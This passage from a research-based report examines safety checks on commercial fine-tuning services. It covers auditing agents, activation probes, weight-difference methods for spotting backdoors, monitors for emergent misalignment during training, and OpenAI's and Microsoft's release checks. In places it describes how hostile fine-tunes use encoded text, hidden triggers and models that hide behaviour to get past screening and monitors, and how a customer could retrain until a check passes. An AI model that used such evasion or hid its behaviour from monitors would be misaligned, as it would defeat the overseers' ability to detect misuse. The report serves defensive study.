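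The absence of public cases is weak evidence that abuse is rare. Anthropic presents its cases as notable examples, not a full count, and providers would struggle to notice a hostile fine-tune that passes screening and communicates in encoded text. Abuse may still be rare, because offenders have easier options. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names mark them as stripped of refusals. Someone who downloads one needs no fine-tuning account and faces no monitor, though the strongest closed models may be more useful.

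After analysing 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic expanded its activation probes to cover the high-risk behaviour it had found. A provider would have to revalidate each such addition on customers' fine-tuned models.

### OpenAI closes its self-serve service

OpenAI's largest change to fine-tuning is to withdraw it in stages. In May 2026 the company stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. According to OpenAI's schedule, in July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. The schedule gives no safety reason. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer guessed that the company wanted to save money.

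Existing fine-tunes will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of the three models that Egler and colleagues used, on January 14, 2027. Fine-tunes of base models that OpenAI keeps in service can stay online longer, and their monitors will still need valid thresholds after new training stops.

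## Auditing a fine-tuning job before the model is released

Before releasing a fine-tuned model, a provider has the customer's training file, the source model and the finished model. Screening the file and running a standard safety test each use only one of these, and the published attacks got past both checks. An audit can use all three. An auditor who finds a strange pattern in the file can write a question based on it, ask both models, and compare their answers to see whether the training changed anything.

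### An agent that investigates the job

Egler and colleagues built such an auditor from Claude Sonnet 4, which they instructed to investigate but did not train for the task. The agent can read the training file one example at a time, get a summary of the whole file, ask both models the same question, and write and run Python code. It can also run HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts, either in its standard form or adapted to a suspected attack, for example by adding an instruction that recurs in the training file. Once it has enough evidence, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider flags any job that reaches a chosen threshold.

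For each set of tools, the researchers audited the eight hostile and five harmless fine-tunes 20 times each, giving 160 audits of hostile models and 100 of harmless ones.

| Tools | Hostile audits flagged at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
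| File and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| File, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| File, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Questioning the models without the file was almost useless, because the agent had nothing to guide its questions. Using the file alone worked much better, but some attacks are hard to detect from a handful of examples. The summary helped the agent find a harmful 1% of an otherwise ordinary file. With all the tools, the agent caught every attack, including the two that used encoded text, in at least some of its 20 audits. It did worst on subliminal learning, where the file contains only numbers.

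A hostile customer who has read the results would presumably choose a method that the agent often misses, so an average over eight attacks overstates the protection against that customer. But Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind current models, and a newer one would probably catch more attacks.

### How much depends on one false alarm

The 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. With all the tools, a threshold strict enough to exclude that false alarm cuts detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. The same problem explains why adding Python appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% in the table. One or two unusually high scores for harmless models can produce a gap like that. The AUC is the same with and without Python, and at 5% false positives the two sets of tools differ by less than a percentage point.

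The 100 audits aren't independent, because they cover only five models, and the researchers set the threshold on the same audits they used to measure detection. Even if the audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. A provider would need to measure the rate again on many more harmless jobs.

Some of the high scores for harmless fine-tunes were also partly justified, because training on general instructions can weaken refusals and the agent sometimes noticed this. In other cases the agent was too suspicious, such as when it treated a protein dataset as a source of false medical information. A single risk score combines whether the customer meant harm with whether the model has become less safe, and these call for different responses. If an honest customer's model has lost its refusals, the provider should repair the model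 and retest the monitors rather than ban the customer.

### Ten hostile jobs in 10,000

Suppose a provider audits 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are hostile. At a detection rate of 56.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the agent catches about 6 of the 10 and raises about 100 false alarms. Only one alarm in 19 is correct. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of jobs that are hostile, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The table keeps p at 0.1% and varies the other two.

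| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Hostile jobs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.2% | 1% | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| 56.2% | 5.4% | 5.6 | 539 | 1% |
| 56.2% | 0.1% | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Cutting false positives tenfold would raise the share of alarms that are correct sevenfold, while perfect detection would barely improve it. The share depends just as much on the assumed number of hostile jobs, for which there is no public figure. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were hostile, 36% of alarms would be correct even at a false-positive rate of 1%.

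A provider that blocked every flagged job would turn away about 18 legitimate customers for each hostile one it stopped. The agent is more useful for deciding which jobs people should review. It would flag about 106 of every 10,000 jobs, each about 50 times as likely to be hostile as the average job. It would still miss about four hostile jobs, so the provider would also need to monitor models after release.

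Running several audits on one job reduces the effect of a single bad judgement. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits using the file and questions, then had another agent read the reports and investigate further. This procedure caught 49.4% of hostile fine-tunes with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one agent with the same tools. The gain over the best single agent was much smaller, because that agent caught 45.3% with no false alarms using the adapted benchmark.

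Cost is unlikely to prevent these audits. One audit with the file and questions took about 24 turns and cost about $1, while the average fine-tune in the study cost $120. Even ten audits per job would add less than a tenth to the cost of the fine-tune.

None of these audits tested an activation monitor. A job can pass because the agent found nothing hostile and still leave the provider with a stale probe. The agent could help revalidate the probe, however, because each harmful answer it gets from the fine-tuned model gives the provider a labelled harmful example suited to that model, which the provider needs to measure recall. Egler and colleagues suggest giving future agents probes and tools that compare the internals of the original and fine-tuned models.

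### One probe trained on many fine-tunes

The probe that caught nearly all the encoded requests in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* might suit an audit before release. The researchers trained it on four kinds of hostile fine-tune and four for ordinary purposes, such as general conversation and questions about proteins, then tested it on fine-tunes left out of its training.

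| Monitor | Accuracy, three unseen encodings | Accuracy, three unseen kinds of harmless fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 96.8–99.5% | 99.6–100% |
| Fine-tuned model judging its own input | 88.5–99.7% | 99.1–99.7% |
| Claude, told to look for coded messages | 80.7–100% | 97.6–99.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |

The probe wasn't the best on every encoding, but its worst result was far better than the others' worst results. The accuracy on harmless fine-tunes isn't a false-positive rate, because those tests included both plainly harmful and ordinary requests.

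This probe differs from a frozen monitor in what it learns to ignore. If fine-tune k shifts every activation by δₖ, a frozen probe's scores move by w·δₖ, as in the worked example of a shifted score. Nothing in the probe's training kept that number small, because it only ever saw the source model. A probe trained on several fine-tunes has to separate harmful from harmless cases in all of them at once:

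minimise Σₖ Σᵢ error(w·(xᵢ + δₖ) + b, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label of example i. If a direction moves a lot from one fine-tune to the next for reasons unrelated to harm, relying on it causes errors, so training tends to reduce its weight. The resulting probe should tolerate the shifts in its training set and, with luck, similar shifts in new models. The study did not run a probe trained only on the source model as a comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from this effect.

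The probe's training data was flawed because the harmful examples came from the hostile fine-tunes and the harmless ones from the ordinary fine-tunes. The probe could therefore have learned partly to recognise a hostile model instead of a harmful request. Its accuracy on harmful requests to ordinary fine-tunes suggests that it also learned to recognise the requests themselves. Recognising a hostile model would still be useful in an audit before release.

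A provider that trains a probe across customers' fine-tunes could also support a guarantee that covers many customers. It could hold out a random sample of customer models from training and measure the probe on each. If the probe met its target on all 59 held-out models, the provider could be 95% confident that it would do so on at least 95% of similar jobs, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With six models, the provider could be 95% confident only for at least about 61% of similar jobs. The calculation assumes that future jobs resemble the sampled ones, so it doesn't cover a customer who designs a job to defeat the probe.

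### What activation differences reveal

Other methods look directly at what the training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

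average difference = mean of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

Averaging the difference across passages cancels much of what is specific to each one and leaves what the fine-tune adds regardless of the text. The researchers translated this average difference into the words most closely associated with it. They also scaled it up and added it to the model's activations while the model wrote. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking began to write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

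An agent built on GPT-5 had to use these clues to work out the purpose of 33 fine-tunes without seeing the training data. The models had 1 to 32 billion weights.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad purpose | Also identified important details |
|---|---|---|
| Clues from activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Clues and up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Up to 50 questions, no clues | 39% | 1% |

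A provider has the training file and can usually tell from it that a job is about, say, baking, so the method is more useful when the file is misleading. One of the 33 models had learned to like cats from a file containing only number sequences, and the agent identified this preference from the clues alone. This is only one model, but Egler and colleagues' agent did worst on this kind of training.

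The trace is strong because the examples in a narrow training set all share a theme, and the model learns to represent that theme all the time. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace. When half the training data was unrelated text, no agent reliably identified even the broad purpose of the training, although some of the models also learned what they were meant to learn less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and training for a whole professional field left a partial one. A faint trace is therefore poor evidence that a job is safe, since many ordinary customers have varied data and a hostile customer could vary theirs deliberately.

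### Reading the weights themselves

A provider can also compare the weights without choosing any text to run through the models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original weight matrix from the fine-tuned one and split the difference into simple parts, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to inputs along a direction v and pushes the activations along a direction u, with strength σ. The strongest parts often correspond to behaviour that the fine-tuning added. The method takes the 20 strongest parts from each of two matrices in every layer and records the normal range of alignment between the activations and each u. It raises an alarm when a request produces an alignment outside that range.

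Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93% of the conversations containing the trigger, with fewer than 1% false positives. In the ninth it flagged 67%. The researchers attribute the lower rate to trigger words that were common in the ordinary traffic used for calibration.

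In effect, the provider gets a new monitor for each fine-tuned model, built from the change that might have made the old one invalid. The monitor needs no labels, but it needs ordinary traffic for calibration. Its false-positive rate is provably at most about 2t/n after n harmless requests, where t is the number of directions. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so that bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 requests, more than a small customer may send in months. The provider could calibrate on stored prompts instead, but they might differ from the customer's. The monitor also raises an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, so before release it can't flag a trigger that no test prompt contains.

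Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried to find the hidden behaviour without the trigger. They tested backdoored versions of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, translating differences in weights and activations into ranked lists of words and comparing these with differences in the models' outputs. Their best weight-based method put a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while a provider would have to spot it among unrelated words.

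For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so in those cases the method had picked up traces of ordinary fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. Many earlier evaluations compared a backdoored model only with its source model and could not have revealed this. The team also tried to hide the backdoors, and no single detection method worked against every attempt.

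Statistics computed from the weights alone give mixed results. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised each LoRA adapter in 20 numbers and trained a classifier to separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. It made no mistakes on unseen adapters for three small models, but a classifier trained on known kinds of poisoning may not recognise a new kind. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tested generalisation harder, by having a classifier identify the subject of fine-tunes made with a dataset it had never seen. Using only the weights, it was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The uncertainty range across datasets is 19% to 64%, so the advantage over guessing may be chance.

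### Checking a model while it trains

Emergent misalignment can develop partway through a training job, and a provider that noticed in time could stop the job. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven directions in the source model's activations, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They found each direction by comparing activations under instructions that encouraged the trait with those under instructions that discouraged it.

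Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and measured the movement along each direction:

drift along a trait = (average activation now − average activation before training)·d

A statistical model then used the seven numbers to estimate how often the fine-tuned model would give misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the estimate exceeded 6%. The directions stay fixed, as they do in a frozen probe, but this method measures the movement that makes a frozen probe unreliable.

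The researchers calibrated the system on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Of 468 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), 217 were misaligned by the 6% standard. The system missed four of these (1.8%) and flagged five of the other 251 (2.0%). Its AUC was 0.989. All five false alarms came from runs that later became misaligned, so the system had flagged those runs early. A check based only on the size of the activation shift missed 24% of the misaligned checkpoints, and one based on training loss, which most developers already monitor, missed 47%.

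The researchers also tested whether the system had merely learned to detect a large change. They trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with dangerous answers in one version and sensible ones in the other. Training on sensible answers moved two of the models about 65% and 72% as far as training on dangerous ones, but made none of the models misaligned. The system missed 6.2% of the misaligned checkpoints in this test and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

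The alarm gives little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became misaligned, it went off before the behaviour changed in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It is mainly useful for deciding, with little compute, when to run a full behavioural test. The evidence on false alarms is also limited, because many of the 251 safe checkpoints come from the early stages of runs that later became misaligned. In the main test, only 12 whole runs stayed safe, all trained on the same dataset.

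Changes to the setup hurt performance more. When the researchers applied the system unchanged to full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, it missed about 21.5% of misaligned checkpoints. Its AUC was still at least 0.92, so the old threshold was again the main problem. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, a version calibrated on the smaller models missed every misaligned checkpoint. Recalibrating on the Qwen model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

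The system did not reliably detect models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not solve the problem. This is the most awkward of its failures for a fine-tuning service because customers may start from an earlier fine-tune, as OpenAI's service allowed. A provider that checks only the latest round of training could then miss harm from an earlier one. Nghiem and colleagues did not test the system on backdoors or on models that hide their behaviour during evaluation.

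*CANARY*, by Parekh (2026), is meant to detect much smaller amounts of harmful data. It runs 10 to 30 prompts through the source and finished models, takes the difference in their activations, and uses a sparse autoencoder to remove features associated with writing style. A large remaining difference marks the model as suspect. On a Qwen model with half a billion weights, the AUC was 1.000 when only 1% of the training examples contained harmful medical advice. A method based on the model's outputs detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%.

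That result warrants caution because all four models in the study had 2 billion weights or fewer, and the harmful data covered only medical advice. One model fell below an AUC of 0.95 with 5% harmful data. Clean and contaminated models were 3.3 standard deviations apart with 1% harmful data and 3.7 apart with 20%. If the score measured contamination, a twentyfold increase should have widened the gap more. The method needs no labelled prompts, but the provider still has to know what a harmless fine-tune would score, which will vary by customer.

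### Training a model to describe itself

An auditor could also ask the finished model what it has learned, though an ordinary model's answer is unreliable. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours and trained a single LoRA adapter to make each one describe its own behaviour. The provider attaches the adapter to a new fine-tune and asks the model about any unusual behaviour. Like the probe for encoded requests, the adapter is trained on many fine-tunes so that it can work on new ones.

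The researchers tested the adapter on nine models that answer harmful requests in encoded text, a kind of behaviour absent from the adapter's training. A separate step condensed the adapter's output into five guesses about each model. They made five attempts per model. One of the guesses was correct in 57.8% of attempts, and seven of the nine models had a correct guess in at least one attempt. The output revealed that the models would answer harmful requests, but never that they encoded their replies.

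On AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide a troubling behaviour, an investigating agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. This rate isn't comparable to the 56.2% for Egler and colleagues' agent, because AuditBench contains no harmless models and gives an investigator ten guesses. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has a high false-positive rate, because it often attributes behaviours from its own training to models that lack them. With ten hostile jobs in 10,000, the provider would be overwhelmed by false alarms. The adapter is better suited to suggesting what a human or an agent should test next on a job already under suspicion.

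### Auditors with less access

An outside auditor may have neither the training file nor the weights. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that needs only the two models' outputs, including the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. The auditor compares the models on a list of possible tasks to find one that the training data may have poisoned. The list has to be broad enough to include the poisoned task.

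When the source model is also missing, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) replaces it with a public model, possibly from another family, trained to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. Prompts on which the trained copy fails to match the suspect model may point to hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor or deliberate underperformance. This method requires access to the suspect model's activations, which a provider has but customers of a closed service normally don't.

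## Release checks at OpenAI and Microsoft

The auditing methods above come from research. OpenAI and Microsoft document simpler release checks, in which the provider runs test prompts on the finished model and evaluates its responses. Neither company's public documents appear to mention retesting an activation monitor on a customer's model.

### OpenAI's thirteen categories

When a fine-tuning job ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of content. They cover hate and harassment (three categories), self-harm (two), sexual content (two), sensitive data (two), violence, illicit acts, propaganda, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many test examples fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed, so the customer can change the training data and try again.

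OpenAI's guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of test examples, so an outsider can't calculate what failure rate a pass rules out. In a job log that Fraser and colleagues published in 2025, training a version of GPT-4o mini took 42 minutes, and OpenAI then spent 13 minutes evaluating the model against its usage policies before the researchers could use it.

OpenAI also continuously runs automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models after release and monitors how customers use them, according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). Its later guide, *Safety checks*, states that the checks cover all fine-tuned models. Neither document gives a schedule or any results.

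### Microsoft's two tests

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud and runs its own checks. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models on offer, describes one test before training and one after.

Before fine-tuning, Microsoft screens the customer's training file for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds content above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails. After training, an automated system simulates a conversation with the new model and scores its replies for the same four kinds of harm. Customers can't deploy a model that produces harmful content above an acceptable rate. They also can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters. They pay nothing for a job that fails either test.

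According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer can pause a fine-tuning job and use the partly trained model, but only after the safety evaluations are complete.

Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable", and doesn't store the training data in connection with the evaluation. This protects the customer's privacy but leaves no record of how easily a model passed, or whether a customer's second version did worse than the first.

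### What a pass says about a monitor

Both companies test the finished model's outputs. A pass means that the model rarely wrote certain kinds of content in response to certain prompts. It is not evidence that a frozen monitor still works, because refusals and monitors are separate safeguards, and either can fail while the other still works.

The categories don't match the subjects of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's monitors either. OpenAI's list has no separate category for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, although "illicit" could include both. Microsoft's four kinds of harm seem to cover little of either subject.

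OpenAI does monitor live requests for some of these dangers. Since GPT-5, it has used a classifier to sort requests to its models by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. The guide says OpenAI may currently block individual users over suspicious biological or chemical activity. The guide doesn't say whether the classifier reads text or activations, or whether it has been validated on fine-tuned models.

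### The same training data, a different result

A release check can also give a different result when the customer has changed nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. The model failed the safety check. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had passed, with the same random seed and settings, and that model also failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again, and that customers might need to wait a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

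The reply doesn't explain what went wrong. Microsoft warns its customers that training with a fixed seed isn't always perfectly repeatable, but the promised update suggests that the fault lay with OpenAI's system. Either way, a pass comes from running one version of the test on one trained model, so a provider that relies on it later needs to have recorded both.

Fraser and colleagues measured this kind of instability under controlled conditions. They did 30 training runs and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 150. Scores differed by up to nine percentage points between runs that differed only in their seed. Scores also varied when they gave the same model the same test five times, with some randomness in how it chose its words, and this variation was generally larger after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned Llama model, asked to insult Asian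 students, scolded the user in one test and wrote racist abuse in another.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, also affected the results. For the Llama models, a higher temperature always raised the average rate of harmful answers. Fraser and colleagues therefore recommend testing at all the settings available to users. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft says which settings its check uses.

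The more categories a model must pass, the more likely it is to fail at least one by chance. If a model has a 97% chance of passing each of 13 categories and the results are independent, it passes all 13 only 67% of the time. An honest customer with such a model would be blocked about one time in three.

A hostile customer can also keep retraining a model until one version passes by chance. If each version has a one-in-five chance of passing, a customer who trains ten with different seeds has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. Neither company mentions a limit on attempts, and Microsoft doesn't charge for failed ones. A provider could counter this by keeping the earlier results and applying a stricter test to each new attempt.

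The published evidence on accidental damage is more encouraging for OpenAI's own service. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the same general instructions that had weakened the open-weight models, it complied with fewer unsafe requests than before. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added safeguards, but couldn't tell whether these acted during training or afterwards. The improvement doesn't show that the release check works, since a check can only block a model, not make it safer. When the fine-tuned models did comply with requests for hate speech, some of their answers were more toxic than the source model's.

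Partway through that experiment, OpenAI warned the researchers that its monitoring of live use had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the 440 test questions asked for political persuasion. The researchers dropped those ten questions. Any customer or outside auditor who tests a fine-tuned model with harmful prompts faces the same problem, so a provider that wants independent tests needs a way to exempt them.

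### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that its check was built for. The service has taken no new customers since May 7, 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs after January 5, 2027. A customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 just before that deadline can use it for about a week, until OpenAI retires the source model on January 14.

OpenAI told customers that it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because fewer of them need it. In an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

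OpenAI's own platform will have few fine-tuned models left to monitor after January. Its supervised fine-tuning guide lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano as starting models. Fine-tunes of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on January 14. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tunes of GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini. The company says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so a few fine-tunes could remain in private use.

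### Where customers can still fine-tune

Many of the same fine-tunes will last longer at Microsoft. The table compares OpenAI's dates with a schedule that Microsoft published by June 2026.

| Source model | OpenAI shuts down fine-tunes | Microsoft's existing customers can train until at least | Microsoft shuts down fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | January 14, 2027 | April 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
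| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | January 14, 2027 | April 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | October 23, 2026 | April 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |
| o4-mini | October 23, 2026 | April 16, 2027 | October 16, 2027 |

Microsoft has already postponed these retirement dates. In February 2026, it planned to retire GPT-4o fine-tunes on March 31, 2027 (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). A monitor on an old fine-tune may therefore have to stay valid for longer than the provider expected when it set the monitor's threshold.

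Under the same schedule, Microsoft closed all the models in the table to new customers in October 2026. The strongest OpenAI model still open to them is probably GPT-5. Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 out of preview in May, but customers need approval to use it. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. OpenAI will retire it from its own service on December 11, 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement.

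Microsoft's description of its safety evaluation doesn't mention GPT-5. Reinforcement fine-tuning would weaken the first of the two tests, which screens the customer's file for harmful text, because the model writes its own answers during training and the screen can't detect which ones the scoring will reward. There is also little evidence on how monitors perform after this kind of training, since none of the probe studies described earlier tested a model that reinforcement learning had substantially changed.

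In June, Microsoft (2026) also released a preview of its own mid-sized model for chat and reasoning, MAI-Thinking-1. The Decoder reported that developers can fine-tune the weights of the new MAI models. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a related service, then in private preview, that applies reinforcement learning to a customer's data and working processes. If such a system keeps producing new versions of a model, each version needs its own test.

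The other models on Microsoft's list are open-weight, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 32B and gpt-oss-20b. Customers can also bring weights they trained elsewhere and run them through Fireworks AI, a hosting company whose service Microsoft sells. The documented safety evaluation is part of a Microsoft fine-tuning job, so it does not cover weights trained elsewhere.

Less is clear about Google and Amazon. In May 2026, Sawers reported that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Sawers didn't describe any safety checks or say which versions customers could fine-tune, so it is unclear whether they include the strongest ones. These details matter because Gemini and Claude are the two model families with published activation monitors.

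Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, launched a fine-tuning service called Tinker in October 2025 for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. A release check is less effective for these models, because a customer whose model fails can download the original weights and train them on rented hardware.

### How many cases a monitor re-test needs

A provider could add a monitor test to the release check with little new tooling. The provider would run a stored set of harmful and harmless cases through the customer's model, apply the monitor at the threshold used in deployment, and count the errors.

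Suppose the monitor misses a share m of harmful cases. The chance that it catches all of n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. If the monitor does catch them all, the provider can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below m, provided that

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m)

which is roughly 3/m for small m. For a miss rate below 5%, n is 59. The same formula works for false alarms: for a rate below 0.1%, the provider needs 2,995 harmless cases with no alarm. Confirming a rate as low as the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its own system would take about 6,000.

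Each of these results holds at 95% confidence on its own. To be 95% confident of both at once, the provider can test each at 97.5%, which takes 72 harmful cases and 3,688 harmless ones.

The 59-case test allows no errors, so a monitor has to be clearly better than the promised level to pass reliably. The monitor in the worked example of a shifted score catches 95% of harmful cases on its source model, and it would fail the test about 95% of the time even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Allowing a few misses helps, as long as the provider fixes the number in advance and uses more cases.

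| Misses allowed | Harmful cases needed | Chance that a monitor with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

All three versions support the same claim, that the miss rate is below 5% at 95% confidence. The largest is the most practical because the smallest would reject nearly half of monitors with a miss rate of only 1%, though a larger sample won't help a weak monitor pass.

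Running the smallest version of the test, which has 3,054 cases, would cost about $29 at the prices OpenAI charged for fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2024, assuming each case has 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. That is about a quarter of the average cost of a fine-tune in Egler and colleagues' study. Testing a monitor that reads only the prompt would cost less, because the model wouldn't have to write any answers.

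### Finding cases that resemble the customer's traffic

The arithmetic assumes that the test cases are independent and typical of the inputs the monitor will receive in use, and both conditions are hard to meet.

Fifty-nine rewordings of one request provide little more evidence than a single case, because a monitor that misses one will probably miss the others. A monitor can also do well on harmful requests overall but fail on one kind of harm. To support the same claim separately for each of 13 categories, a provider would need 767 harmful cases, 59 per category, with no misses. Testing each category separately can matter because, when Shire and Kim attacked a single category, only labelled prompts from that category exposed the attack.

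Harmless cases should come from the customer's own field, but there may be no traffic to sample before release. The provider could use the training file instead, but it is usually too small, since OpenAI recommends starting with 50 examples. Examples used in training may also produce different activations from new ones, so the provider should hold some out of training.

The provider can solve much of this problem after release by using the customer's traffic. It can run the monitor on the first 3,000 requests without blocking any, and have people review only the ones it flags. Nearly all the requests will be harmless, so dividing the number of wrong flags by 3,000 gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate without anyone labelling the rest. If a customer's privacy terms don't allow even that much review, the test would have to run inside the customer's own workspace and report only the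 counts.

Customer traffic doesn't help find harmful requests that a monitor misses, because harmful requests are rare and the missed ones aren't flagged. Test requests have to be written in the customer's style, for example as clinical notes for a hospital, and an auditing agent could draft them. Checking a monitor that reads answers also requires harmful answers, which a model that refuses every request won't produce. The provider can instead feed the model an answer written elsewhere and record its activations as it processes the text, although the model's own wording might produce different activations.

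If the monitor fails, the provider can reset the threshold, try realignment or retrain the probe. The provider then needs fresh cases for the next test, because a threshold will look better on the cases used to choose it than on new traffic.

### Comparing verdicts case by case

A monitor can have the same recall on a source model and a customer's fine-tuned version while catching different cases. Suppose it catches 95 of 100 harmful cases on each. On the customer's model, it could miss five cases it used to catch and catch the five it used to miss, which would change ten verdicts. The five newly missed cases might all be about the same subject, which a reviewer would see only by reading them.

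Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how far totals understate changes in verdicts and recommends comparing verdicts in this way. The experiment involved no fine-tuning. Khatri trained 768 probes on three open-weight models and changed only the numerical precision and the batch size (the number of requests the hardware processes together), both of which slightly alter the rounding in a model's calculations. Accuracy barely changed, and the change in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

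When both runs read the same prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. For probes that read the model's answers, 0.12% to 0.15% of verdicts changed when the two runs produced the same text, and 12.9% changed when rounding had led the model to choose different words.

The probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, so these rates may not apply to a misuse monitor. The method also works for fine-tuning, where the customer's model will almost always word its answers differently from the source model. A provider can first run identical text through both models, so that any change in the probe's classifications comes from the new weights. It can then let the customer's model write its own answers and count the further changes caused by the new wording.

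Khatri also advises stating the serving configuration with the result. A provider should therefore re-test the fine-tuned model at the precision and batch sizes it uses for the customer, and repeat the source model's test under more than one configuration. The number of the source model's verdicts that change between configurations is the background rate for judging the fine-tune.

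## When the law treats a fine-tune as a new model

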